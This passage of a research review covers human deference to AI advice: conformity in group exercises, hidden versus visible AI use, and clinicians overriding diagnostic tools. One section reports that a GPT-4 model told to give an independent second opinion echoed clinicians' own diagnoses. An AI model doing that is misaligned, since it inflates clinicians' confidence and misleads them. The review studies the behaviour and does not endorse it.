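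Teachers have the same problem when they ask for a show of hands. Jeffrey Stowell and colleagues (2010) had psychology students answer controversial questions by raising their hands or by using clickers, handheld devices that hide who gave which answer. The clicker answers were more varied. Dan Levy, Joshua Yardley and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) also compared the two methods and found that students who raised their hands tended to vote with the majority. Walking to a corner is at least as public as raising a hand, and it takes longer, so people have more time to see where others are going.

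Rank makes this worse, because if a senior doctor walks to a corner first, a junior who chooses another one is contradicting her in public. Groups can also decide where someone should stand. When Kole asked a group to line up by their ability to express anger, one or two staff members began to move towards the "inability" end, but the patients insisted that they stay in the middle because they saw the staff as normal.

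### When an evaluator can see who relied on the AI

Two experiments by David Almog, of Northwestern University, show that being watched changes how people treat AI recommendations in particular. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports the larger one. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers through the job site Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. The workers chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch. Almog correctly told them that the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

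A human resources specialist would then score the workers, and the firm would invite 30 percent of them back at double the pay. A third of the workers knew that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were right, while the rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all of them that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be in another session of the same job with the same AI.

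| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when worker and AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answers right | 55% | 56% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers whose AI use was visible did not make up for switching less. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, which were hardly more accurate, and they were no better at choosing which recommendations to reject. When Almog cancelled a random 14 percent of the switches in the private group's data, that group's gain from the AI fell to the visible group's level. No worker was more accurate alone than the AI, and a worker who followed every recommendation would have got 85 percent right, more than the average in either group.

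Almog explains the drop with a simple model. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever she is less sure of her own answer than the AI's accuracy warrants. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for switching, her threshold falls:

threshold for switching = AI's accuracy − expected penalty for a switch

The penalty is measured in correct answers. Suppose she thinks switching is as bad as losing a tenth of a correct answer. Her threshold for keeping her own answer then drops from 85 to 75 percent, so when she is 80 percent sure she keeps it, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

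Workers do penalize each other for using AI. Almog asked those he had rehired from the visible groups to score 20 profiles of other workers. Their pay depended on how accurate their eventual partner was. Each percentage point of accuracy added about one point to a profile's score, and each percentage point of AI use took off 0.36, so three extra switches lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. In the model, a worker who expected that penalty would switch only when she was less than 49 percent sure.

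The penalty has some basis, since of two workers with the same final accuracy, the one who switched less was probably more accurate without the AI. But the evaluators were supposed to predict final accuracy, because workers would have the AI on the job.

Almog tried to reassure half of the visible group by telling them that the specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork, but they behaved just like the other half. In a questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet those expectations by using the AI less.

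Almog also let the workers choose one of three compliments for their public feedback. When the feedback would not mention how much they had used the AI, 11.9 percent chose "confidence in your own judgment". When they expected it to show whether they had used the AI more than average, 25.8 percent did. He takes this as evidence that people fear looking unsure of themselves. That is plausible, but the instructions had reminded the second group that heavy reliance might worry future employers, which may have put the fear in some people's minds.

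The smaller experiment removed the career incentive. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) gave the same kind of task to 220 people on Prolific, who could earn a $5 bonus if one randomly chosen answer was right. Afterwards, everyone had a one- or two-minute video call with him to hear the result. Half knew he would also compare their use of the AI with the average. This half changed their answers on 4.5 percentage points fewer images than the control group, which did so on 44 percent. Their accuracy was 78.2 percent, compared with 80.9 percent in the control group.

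So people gave up some of their chance of a bonus to look better to a stranger they would probably never meet again. Of the 110 people whose AI use Almog would review, 42 said the call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 of the 110 in the control group. The effect came mostly from non-white participants, and white participants showed no response. But only about 84 participants were non-white, and the comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

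Neither experiment asked people to move around a room, and judging blurred pictures is very different from caring for patients. But a nurse who walks to the "defer" corner in front of her manager reveals much the same thing as a worker whose switches are recorded. If she has the same worry as that worker, this exercise will understate how often people defer.

### Pressure to agree with the machine

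Social pressure can also push people towards the AI. An abstract by Lior Zalmanson, in the programme of a workshop at the German university JGU Mainz, describes four studies modelled on the conformity experiments, with 1,445 crowd-workers in all. The workers classified simple images that they could get perfectly right without help, but "substantial percentages" of them followed wrong AI recommendations. The abstract doesn't give the percentages.

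Workers conformed partly because they were uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI. Zalmanson attributes this discomfort to the legitimacy of algorithms in workplaces and in society. Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions would have large real-life effects, which is somewhat reassuring for medicine.

These results are compatible with Almog's. Almog's workers feared that an evaluator might think less of them for using the AI, while Zalmanson's felt awkward about rejecting it. Which worry is stronger probably depends on who else is in the room. Staff may crowd into the "defer" corner if their employer has just bought the tool, and avoid it among colleagues who pride themselves on independent judgement. A facilitator who sees only where people stand cannot tell which worry influenced them or correct for it.

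### Why 24 people count as about seven

Even if everybody in a room answered honestly, a researcher would learn less from them than from the same number of unconnected people. Nurses on one ward share a manager, a tool and experience of using it, so they tend to answer alike. Statisticians measure this similarity as the correlation between answers from people in the same room. If half of all nurses would override an alert, a correlation of 0.1 means that two nurses from the same room agree 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two unconnected nurses.

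That small difference matters because each person resembles everyone else in the room:

effective sample = total number of people ÷ (1 + (people per room − 1) × correlation)

One room of 24 people counts as 24 ÷ (1 + 23 × 0.1), or about 7, independent people. The margin of error on a share near half is then about 36 percentage points either way, compared with 20 for 24 independent people. Four such rooms have 96 people, who count as about 29, with a margin of 18 points.

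Using more rooms helps more than adding people to one room. With a correlation of 0.1, a single room can never count for more than ten people, however many are in it, but the same 96 people in eight rooms of 12 would count as about 46.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. If it were 0.3, a room of 24 would count as about three independent people, and letting people watch each other move probably increases the correlation. The calculation applies only to conclusions about nurses in general. If a ward manager wants to know what her own 24 nurses think, she has asked all of them and only has to worry about whether they answered honestly.

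### Workshops with workers about AI

In workshops with workers, researchers usually have participants write and talk rather than walk to a corner of the room. The workshops differ most in whether the participants share an employer and whether they can also speak privately.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop on the European Union's AI Act that a company held during paid working time for three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner. The researchers split them into groups that balanced knowledge and seniority, which gave every group some expertise but also put junior staff next to senior colleagues. For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) ran online workshops where 15 designers of software interfaces discussed invented situations, such as a manager ordering a team to use AI. For *Knowledge Workers' Perspectives on AI Training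 for Responsible AI Use*, Zhang and Lee (2025) brought together 39 workers, mostly specialists in labour law, human resources, standards or training.

| Workshop | Participants | Length | Private answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged AI Governance | 8 people from one company | 90 minutes | Surveys before and after |
| Cha and colleagues | 15 designers in five groups, three of them each from one organisation | 2.5 hours | Interviews with 14 afterwards |
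| Zhang and Lee | 39 people from 26 countries | 1 hour | Interviews with 17 afterwards |
| CreativeMornings | Creative professionals, number not given | Not given | None reported |

Cha and colleagues added the interviews because people may not talk openly in a group about colleagues, pressure from the organisation or their own feelings. Their small groups also help with the sampling problem. If answers within each group correlated at 0.1, the 15 designers, in groups averaging three, would count as about 12 or 13 independent people, more than a single room of 24 nurses would.

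The questions in Zhang and Lee's workshop steered people toward the risks of AI tools. Each group discussed a tool that the researchers had matched to a threat to workers' rights, such as bias in performance reviews. The prompts asked what concerned participants, what they would ask the vendor and how they would improve the design. Zhang and Lee acknowledge that this may have influenced what people said, but argue that few people think about such risks unprompted. That is reasonable for a training session. But no prompt asked about benefits, so the concerns people raised are not evidence that workers see more harm than good in these tools.

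None of the four workshops asked what people would do when a recommendation contradicts their own judgement, so they are more useful here as examples of how to get people talking than as evidence about deferring to AI tools.

Asking for written answers also has a drawback, because some people may not hand one in. In *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, Davies describes an hour with 31 members of a Women's Institute, a British women's club, in a village hall. At the end he asked them to write down a message for industry, government or the community, and only 15 handed in a card, possibly because time was short. When people answer by moving around a room, everyone has to stand somewhere, so the count is complete but includes people with no opinion.

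### A better procedure

Researchers have found ways around some of this method's faults, and a facilitator could combine them. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a study of workshops on choosing AI products, participants spent 15 minutes rating three ideas on their own sheets, and the groups also made a shared chart. *Development of a stakeholder-informed framework for the implementation of surgical sabermetrics*, on measuring surgeons' performance with video and sensors, used a "waterfall technique to reduce herd bias". In this technique, people typically prepare their answers and then send them all at once.

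Målqvist (2018), in *Community agency and empowerment*, recorded where 38 officials, researchers and aid workers placed markers on a chart at a workshop on disease outbreaks. The chart had two crossing axes, one for whether a statement was accurate and the other for whether it was relevant. Participants placed their markers alone, then discussed the statement in groups and could move their markers. The average for "Information changes behavior" was −0.05, almost exactly neutral, but the markers were widely spread, so the average alone would have made the participants seem undecided when they disagreed. Målqvist recorded only the final positions, so we can't tell how far the discussion changed people's answers.

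With these lessons, the exercise with the 24 nurses could run like this:

1. Each nurse reads the scenario and privately writes down whether she would defer, override or query, how sure she is, and what it depends on. She puts a code on the sheet instead of her name.
2. On a signal, everybody walks to a corner at the same time.
3. A helper counts the people in each corner and writes the numbers down.
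4. The facilitator asks people in each corner for their reasons, starting with the most junior, and lets people move.
5. Each nurse writes a second private answer under the same code.

Suppose the results look like this:

| | Defer | Override | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| First private answer | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Position before the discussion | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Second private answer | 5 | 5 | 14 |

At least four nurses stood somewhere that didn't match their answer sheets before anyone had given a reason, so they were probably avoiding the "defer" corner. Five nurses chose deferring again once they could answer in private. The discussion seems to have had more effect on overriding, which fell from eight private answers to five. The codes are necessary to track individual changes, because the totals would stay the same if four nurses switched from deferring to overriding and four others switched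 the opposite way.

Even when everyone walks at the same time, people can still glance at each other. For a sensitive question, the facilitator can collect the answer sheets, shuffle them and hand them out again, so that everyone stands for somebody else's answer. The group then sees how opinion divides without learning who thinks what. But people can't explain someone else's answer, so the reasons have to come from the sheets. People who can't easily walk to a corner or see where others are standing need another way to answer, such as holding up a card or voting online. So do remote participants, who made up two of the eight people in the AI Act workshop.

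Managers should stay out of the room, and participants need to know what those managers will see. In *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), design students drafted AI rules for their own course. The lead researcher was a faculty member and so could read only transcripts without names, and the student leaders repeatedly reminded participants of this. A hospital could similarly keep nurses' sheets from their managers.

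No published study seems to validate physical sorting as a research instrument, with or without these changes. Nobody appears to have checked whether people stand where they would have answered in private, whether they would stand in the same place a week later, or whether their position predicts what they do at work. The first check would be cheap. Researchers could randomly assign some groups to write down their answers before moving and others to move straight away, then compare where people end up. Each group would count as one cluster, so the comparison would need dozens of groups.

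## What professionals do in experiments when the tool disagrees

Results vary widely in experiments that compare professionals' answers before and after they see an AI recommendation. When the tool disagreed with them, clinicians adopted its answer about 79 percent of the time in one recent study and about 11 percent in another.

### Thirteen clinicians and 100 ears

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), Yi, Chae and colleagues had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 endoscope images of eardrums. The clinicians were three professors of otology (ear medicine), five senior residents and five junior residents. For each image, they chose between chronic infection with a hole in the eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images in a different order with an AI prediction beside each one. The tool gave no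 confidence score or explanation, and it was right on 95 of the 100 images.

This produced 1,300 pairs of answers. In 499 of them, the clinician's first answer differed from the tool's.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Switch rate (adopted the tool's answer) | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| Final answer right after adopting it | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
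| Final answer right after rejecting it | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 31.7% |

Clinicians were right in the end in 412 of the 499 conflicts. Had they always adopted the tool's answer, they would have been right in about 445 (the published totals allow for 443 to 448). Nearly all of the gap comes from the junior residents, who got 187 conflicts right and would have got at least 211 by always deferring. The senior residents did about as well as the tool, and the professors would have gained only two to four right answers. So the more experienced clinicians rejected advice selectively enough that overriding the tool barely reduced their accuracy, while most of the juniors' overrides were mistakes.

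With the tool, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors, while 46 right answers became wrong. In 33 of those 46, the tool had agreed with the clinician's first answer, so automation bias can't explain the change. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to ordinary variation in how the same person reads an image three months apart. They also worry that the AI led professors to see disease in images they had first read correctly. The totals give this little support, because they imply that the tool had disagreed with the professor's first answer in at most three of the 15 cases where a professor's right answer became wrong.

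The study's conditions favored the tool in some ways. The researchers used only images that two experts had agreed on, which probably removed the hardest cases. The session with AI always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Clinicians also spent a median of three seconds on each image and could not examine the patient or order a test. Even so, in 14 of the 104 cases where clinicians rejected the tool's answer, they gave one that was neither their first diagnosis nor the tool's.

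### Correct advice that doctors ignored

Doctors in other experiments were much less willing to change their minds. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become cancerous. They judged the videos without AI, then again with a tool that highlighted suspicious areas.

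The endoscopists disregarded correct advice and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of all 1,034 decisions, but in most of those decisions the doctor was right from the start. The ear study's 21 percent is not directly comparable, because it is the share of contradicting recommendations that clinicians rejected. In the 240 decisions where the endoscopist started wrong and the tool was right, the endoscopist switched to the right answer in only 86 (36 percent).

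Following the tool every time would have raised accuracy from 74.5 to 85.1 percent, or by about 11 points, according to Roser and colleagues' counts. It would have fixed 165 of the doctors' wrong answers but lost 55 that they got right when the tool was wrong. Roser and colleagues suggest a larger gain, writing that "blind trust" in the tool would have led to correct assessments in around 16 percent more cases.

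In interviews, the endoscopists often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the tool, except that it "did not feel right".

Dermatologists changed their answers even less. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw an AI rating and could then revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80 percent accurate. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point to 65 percent, although following the AI every time would have given 79 percent. The scoring may slightly understate the AI's influence, because it counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a doctor could move towards the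 AI's rating and still be marked wrong.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested decisions under time pressure. Their 35 participants, mostly surgeons and emergency or critical care doctors, watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice reported the findings while a clock ran. In half the decisions, the screen summarised the information and then showed a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time.

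In 134 of those 408 decisions, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In 66 others, they had a wrong answer when a correct recommendation arrived, and they corrected it in 15. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a right answer, they switched to it in 2 of 31 decisions.

Participants still did better with the summary and recommendation than with no AI, and took no longer. Their accuracy did not differ detectably between cases where the recommendation was right and cases where it was wrong, so the benefit may not have come mainly from following the advice. One emergency physician said a recommendation that contradicted their own thinking was useful even when it was wrong, because it forced them "to stop and think".

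The measures of reliance make these four experiments easier to compare. Most of the percentages below come from recalculating the papers' counts.

| Experiment | Tool wrong | Switch rate in conflicts | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, ears | 5% | 79% | about 85% | about 70% |
| Roser and colleagues, Barrett's oesophagus | 15% | 34% | 36% | 71% |
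| Mastrianni and colleagues, trauma | 25% | 18% | 23% | 94% |
| Küper and colleagues, skin | 21% | 11% | 10% | 86% |

(Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person started wrong and the tool was right, and relative self-reliance the reverse.)

Clinicians deferred most to the most accurate tool, which is sensible, but four studies of such different tasks can't show that accuracy was the reason. The procedure probably mattered too, because people find it easier to agree with a tool when they don't have to admit a mistake they made a minute ago. The dermatologists and trauma doctors had just committed themselves to an answer and had to take it back to agree with the tool. The ear clinicians saw the AI's prediction before they answered again, three months later, when they had probably forgotten their first answer.

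### Experience and algorithm aversion

Experienced clinicians usually defer less. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that experts rely too little on AI and novices too much. In the ear study, the professors had the lowest switch rate, but they were also more accurate than the residents to begin with, so they had better reasons to reject the tool's advice.

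The Barrett's experts had less justification for keeping their own answers. Without the tool, they were 71 percent accurate and the non-experts were 68 percent accurate, while the tool was 85 percent accurate. When they were wrong and the tool was right, the experts corrected themselves in 28 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for the non-experts. The experts were more confident than the non-experts whether or not the AI was right.

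The gap between 28 and 38 percent could be due to chance. Roser and colleagues do report a significant difference between the groups, but it depends on only 11 cases in which doctors abandoned a right answer that the tool supported, five among experts and six among non-experts. They also say that only four of the doctors were experts, yet they attribute 282 decisions to them, more than four people could have made if each judged 48 videos in this part of the study.

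The dermatologists with more years of experience relied slightly less on the AI. But those with more than five years' experience gained about as much accuracy from it as those with less.

In these experiments, doctors rejected advice that was better than their own judgement. They may have been reluctant to follow a machine, which would be algorithm aversion, or they may have been attached to their first answers, as people often are when another person advises them. It is unclear which, because none of the experiments gave a comparison group the same advice from a human colleague.

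### Wrong advice that doctors followed

Researchers measuring automation bias usually plant errors in the advice. The best-known example is a 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists, led by Thomas Dratsch. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how the radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

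*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with sound recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

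If the errors did no harm in the three sound cases, the loss in the three flawed cases was about 28 points. So training did not protect these physicians, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so the gap includes the help physicians lost as well as the harm the errors did. Measuring the harm alone requires a comparison with no advice. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases. Their accuracy was 73 percent without AI and about 11 percentage points lower with a systematically biased AI model. Explanations of the model's output did not significantly reduce the loss.

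Comparing doctors with and without the AI's suggestion matters because they sometimes make the same mistake on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses while doctors were still asking questions. In cases at risk of over-reliance, doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 56.9 percent of the time when they could see it and 40.4 percent of the time when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. Without the hidden condition, all 56.9 percent might have looked like automation bias.

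Better signals about individual cases may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

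### AI as a first or second opinion

Physicians with access to a good language model do not necessarily use it well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to a model and 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls this sobering for advocates of human-AI collaboration.

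Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same cases and scoring but made the collaboration more structured. They set up a version of GPT-4 to assess each case, compare its views with the clinician's, and describe where they agreed and disagreed. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's opinion first. The other 43 answered on their own with conventional resources before consulting it.

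| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The figure for AI alone comes from the paper's results, while its abstract gives 90 percent.)

Neither order was significantly better overall, and neither group of clinicians outscored the AI. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. When the AI is accurate, a system that encourages clinicians to agree with it will tend to look good. Showing the AI's answer first could be worse when the AI is less accurate, because a clinician who has already seen a wrong answer has no independent judgement to compare it with.

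Getting the AI's opinion second caused a different problem. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, but it seems to have used them anyway. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list in 48 percent of sampled cases when it had the clinician's answers, compared with 3 percent when it didn't. The sample was small (29 cases in each group), but the gap is very large.

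A clinician who gives a chatbot her diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may find that it agrees with her even when a fresh analysis would have reached a different conclusion. She may then become more confident for no good reason. She can avoid this by asking for the chatbot's view before sharing her own, in a conversation that contains only the facts of the case.

The trial also shows that consulting an AI can make a decision worse. Among the clinicians who consulted it second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

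### Answers between yes and no

The labels "accept" and "reject" leave out much of what clinicians do when they make treatment decisions. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 intensive care physicians to think aloud while they planned treatment for complex sepsis cases. Some of the AI displays showed a recommended plan, and others showed predicted risks or what other clinicians had done for similar patients.

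Physicians often agreed with part of a recommendation. One AI plan added a second drug to raise a patient's blood pressure. Many physicians thought she might eventually need it, but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug only if the fluids failed. If a form offered only "accept" and "reject", two physicians who intended to do the same thing might tick different boxes.

Physicians adopted advice that contradicted their first assessment much less often. They did so only when something on the screen surprised them and they worked out a new explanation for the patient's condition. The AI's plan then fitted their own reasoning, so it is unclear whether they were deferring to it.

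Rejecting the AI could also be productive. One physician disagreed with a display that favoured giving neither fluids nor blood-pressure drugs, looked for reasons the patient needed the drugs, and found a possible kidney diagnosis that supported using them. In other cases, the mention of a treatment was enough to make physicians consider it. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw an AI display considered a drug to remove excess fluid, compared with one of the six who saw no AI.

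Physicians tended to deal with uncertainty by gathering more information, which in intensive care can mean starting a treatment. They might give a small amount of fluid to see how the patient responds, but a record of the order would look like a decision to treat.

Thinking aloud probably made the physicians more deliberate than they would be on a busy night. The study is also too small to show how common each response is, so it is most useful for identifying responses that other experiments miss.

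### Whether stated trust predicts reliance

Several experiments measured trust and behaviour in the same people. People who say they trust a tool generally follow it more, but the relationship is fairly weak.

Küper and colleagues found that the dermatologists' trust in the AI explained 5.8 percent of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice. They also reported that trust explained 24 percent of the variation in relative AI reliance, but the accompanying test statistic corresponds to about 6 percent. Trust made the dermatologists more likely to accept correct advice and also more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. A high trust score therefore predicts that people will defer more often, but not that they will make better decisions.

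The kind of question matters. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* compared three questionnaires among 146 people whose first judgement about a health problem differed from the AI's.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with reliance | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI health advice | 0.35 | 12% |
| Trust in automated systems | 0.24 | 6% |
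| General tendency to trust | 0.07 | under 1% |

Questionnaires predicted behaviour better when they matched the situation more closely. So a workforce survey of general trust in technology barely predicts who will defer to a particular tool.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, reports the same overall correlation between trust and following the AI as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, probably from the same data. But *Show me the evidence* also reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups that received different kinds of explanation. Unless that is a misprint, people who trusted the AI more than others in their group tended to agree with it less, and the overall figure reflects differences between the groups.

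Trust at a particular moment seems to predict more. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors recruited online each diagnosed 30 invented patients. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses on the next case, compared with 8 percent otherwise. When trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

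These differences are large, but nobody assigned trust at random, so some doctors may both trust AI more and know less about the conditions in the test. Srinivasan and Thomason randomised how the AI responded to changes in trust. Showing arguments for its diagnosis when trust was low, and arguments against it when trust was high, reduced errors of reliance by up to 38 percent. A forced pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

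People may also distrust advice and take it anyway. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases, each with an AI recommendation. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. They rejected 16 percent of the correct ones.

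That is less alarming than it sounds, because participants could tell right advice from wrong to some extent. Their decisions were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent if they had accepted everything and 52 percent if they had rejected everything. They never gave their own judgement before seeing the advice, so some who accepted a wrong recommendation may have already agreed with it. The study also doesn't test whether trusting one recommendation less than another made a participant more likely to reject it.

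A general intention to follow a tool is even harder to interpret. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, found that 79 percent of 102 Indonesian doctors agreed they would follow the tool's recommendations. With its help they classified heart risk correctly in about 27 more cases out of 100. But the doctors did not record a first judgement, and the tool's advice came from clinicians, not from a working model. The trial shows that the advice was useful, but not how often doctors followed it when they disagreed.

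### What test cases leave out

As in a survey, a wrong answer in these experiments has no consequences for a patient or a career. Mastrianni and colleagues' participants worried that in a real emergency, going against the AI could make their team distrust them or lead to legal trouble. One surgical resident said they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in real time. So although these doctors very rarely gave in to wrong recommendations, doctors on a ward might do so more often, especially juniors. Liability could also have the opposite effect and make doctors reluctant to let a machine change their minds.

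Participants also usually work alone. At work, a clinician who disagrees with a tool can ask a colleague, and may care what that colleague thinks of her. In Almog's experiments, people deferred less when an evaluator could see them do it, and most clinical experiments have no such evaluator.

Written cases also leave out the work of gathering information. Everett and colleagues point out that their cases supplied the patient's history, examination and test results, whereas doctors normally have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A tool may cause more trouble at that stage, because a doctor who accepts its diagnosis early may never ask the question whose answer would have disproved it.

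Experimenters also plant far more errors than a good tool would make. The advice was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 11 of the 21 cases the nurses saw. Participants who catch several mistakes in an hour have good reason to become suspicious. A nurse whose tool is wrong once a month has much less reason to check it, so experiments may underestimate how often people would miss a rare error. Planted errors may also be more or less convincing than a tool's usual errors, depending on who wrote them.

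The experiments are also unrealistic because they give immediate feedback. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study and the nurses in Choudhury and colleagues' study found out after every case whether the AI had been right. At work, feedback may take months or never come, so people have little chance to learn when to trust a tool.

### The cost of overriding a better tool

As tools become more accurate, the same habit of overriding them does more harm. Suppose a clinician answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and her errors are independent of the tool's. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

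| Tool's accuracy | Conflicts | Tool right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 380 | 140 | 240 |
| 80% | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| 90% | 260 | 180 | 80 |
| 95% | 230 | 190 | 40 |
| 99% | 206 | 198 | 8 |

Compared with deferring every time, overriding every time gains her 100 right answers with the 70 percent tool and loses her 150 with the 95 percent tool. Her skill and behaviour are the same in both cases, so results from older tools soon become outdated. A doctor who learned to ignore a mediocre system a few years ago may now be rejecting good advice.

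The benefit of checking also shrinks. With the 99 percent tool, a clinician who investigated all 206 conflicts would find the tool wrong in eight. Whether that justifies 206 extra tests or conversations depends on how serious the eight errors are and whether a quick check would reveal most of them.

The independence assumption favors the clinician, because people and tools often struggle with the same cases, and she would then catch fewer of the tool's mistakes. But the table also treats every conflict alike. Accuracy that averages 95 percent may be much lower for unusual patients, and the average doesn't apply when the clinician has relevant information that the tool lacks, as Adam Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter.

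## What the records of working systems show

Courts, hospitals and companies keep logs of what their software recommended and what their staff then did. These logs often cover tens of thousands of real decisions, which had consequences for the people who made them. But staff usually see the recommendation before they decide, so a log can't show whether someone who followed it deferred to the software or agreed with it. An "override" in a log means only that the final decision differed from the recommendation.

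Drug alerts are the longest-running example. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another, the prescribing software shows a warning, which the doctor can dismiss. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of such alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues later had reviewers judge whether each override in a sample was appropriate. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the reviewers judged inappropriate.

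| Setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinics (2014) | 53% | 53% | about 25% |
| Hospital wards (2018) | 73% | 60% | about 29% |

The override rate was 20 percentage points higher on the wards, but the share of alerts that doctors wrongly overrode was only about four points higher. Most of the extra overrides were reasonable, probably because the wards' software showed more warnings that didn't matter.

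### When nobody learns the right answer

A reviewer can check a drug alert against the patient's chart. In a US bail case, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. These decisions are harder to check because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates those missing outcomes for a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The records cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool, a points system much simpler than today's AI, scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of a new arrest and of missing a court date. It recommended jail for the 16 percent with the highest score for new arrests and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins.

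Judges overrode 18 percent of the tool's recommendations. They released 54 percent of the defendants it recommended jailing and jailed 12 percent of those it recommended releasing. Slightly more than half of all overrides were harsher than the recommendation, because the tool recommended release about five times as often as jail.

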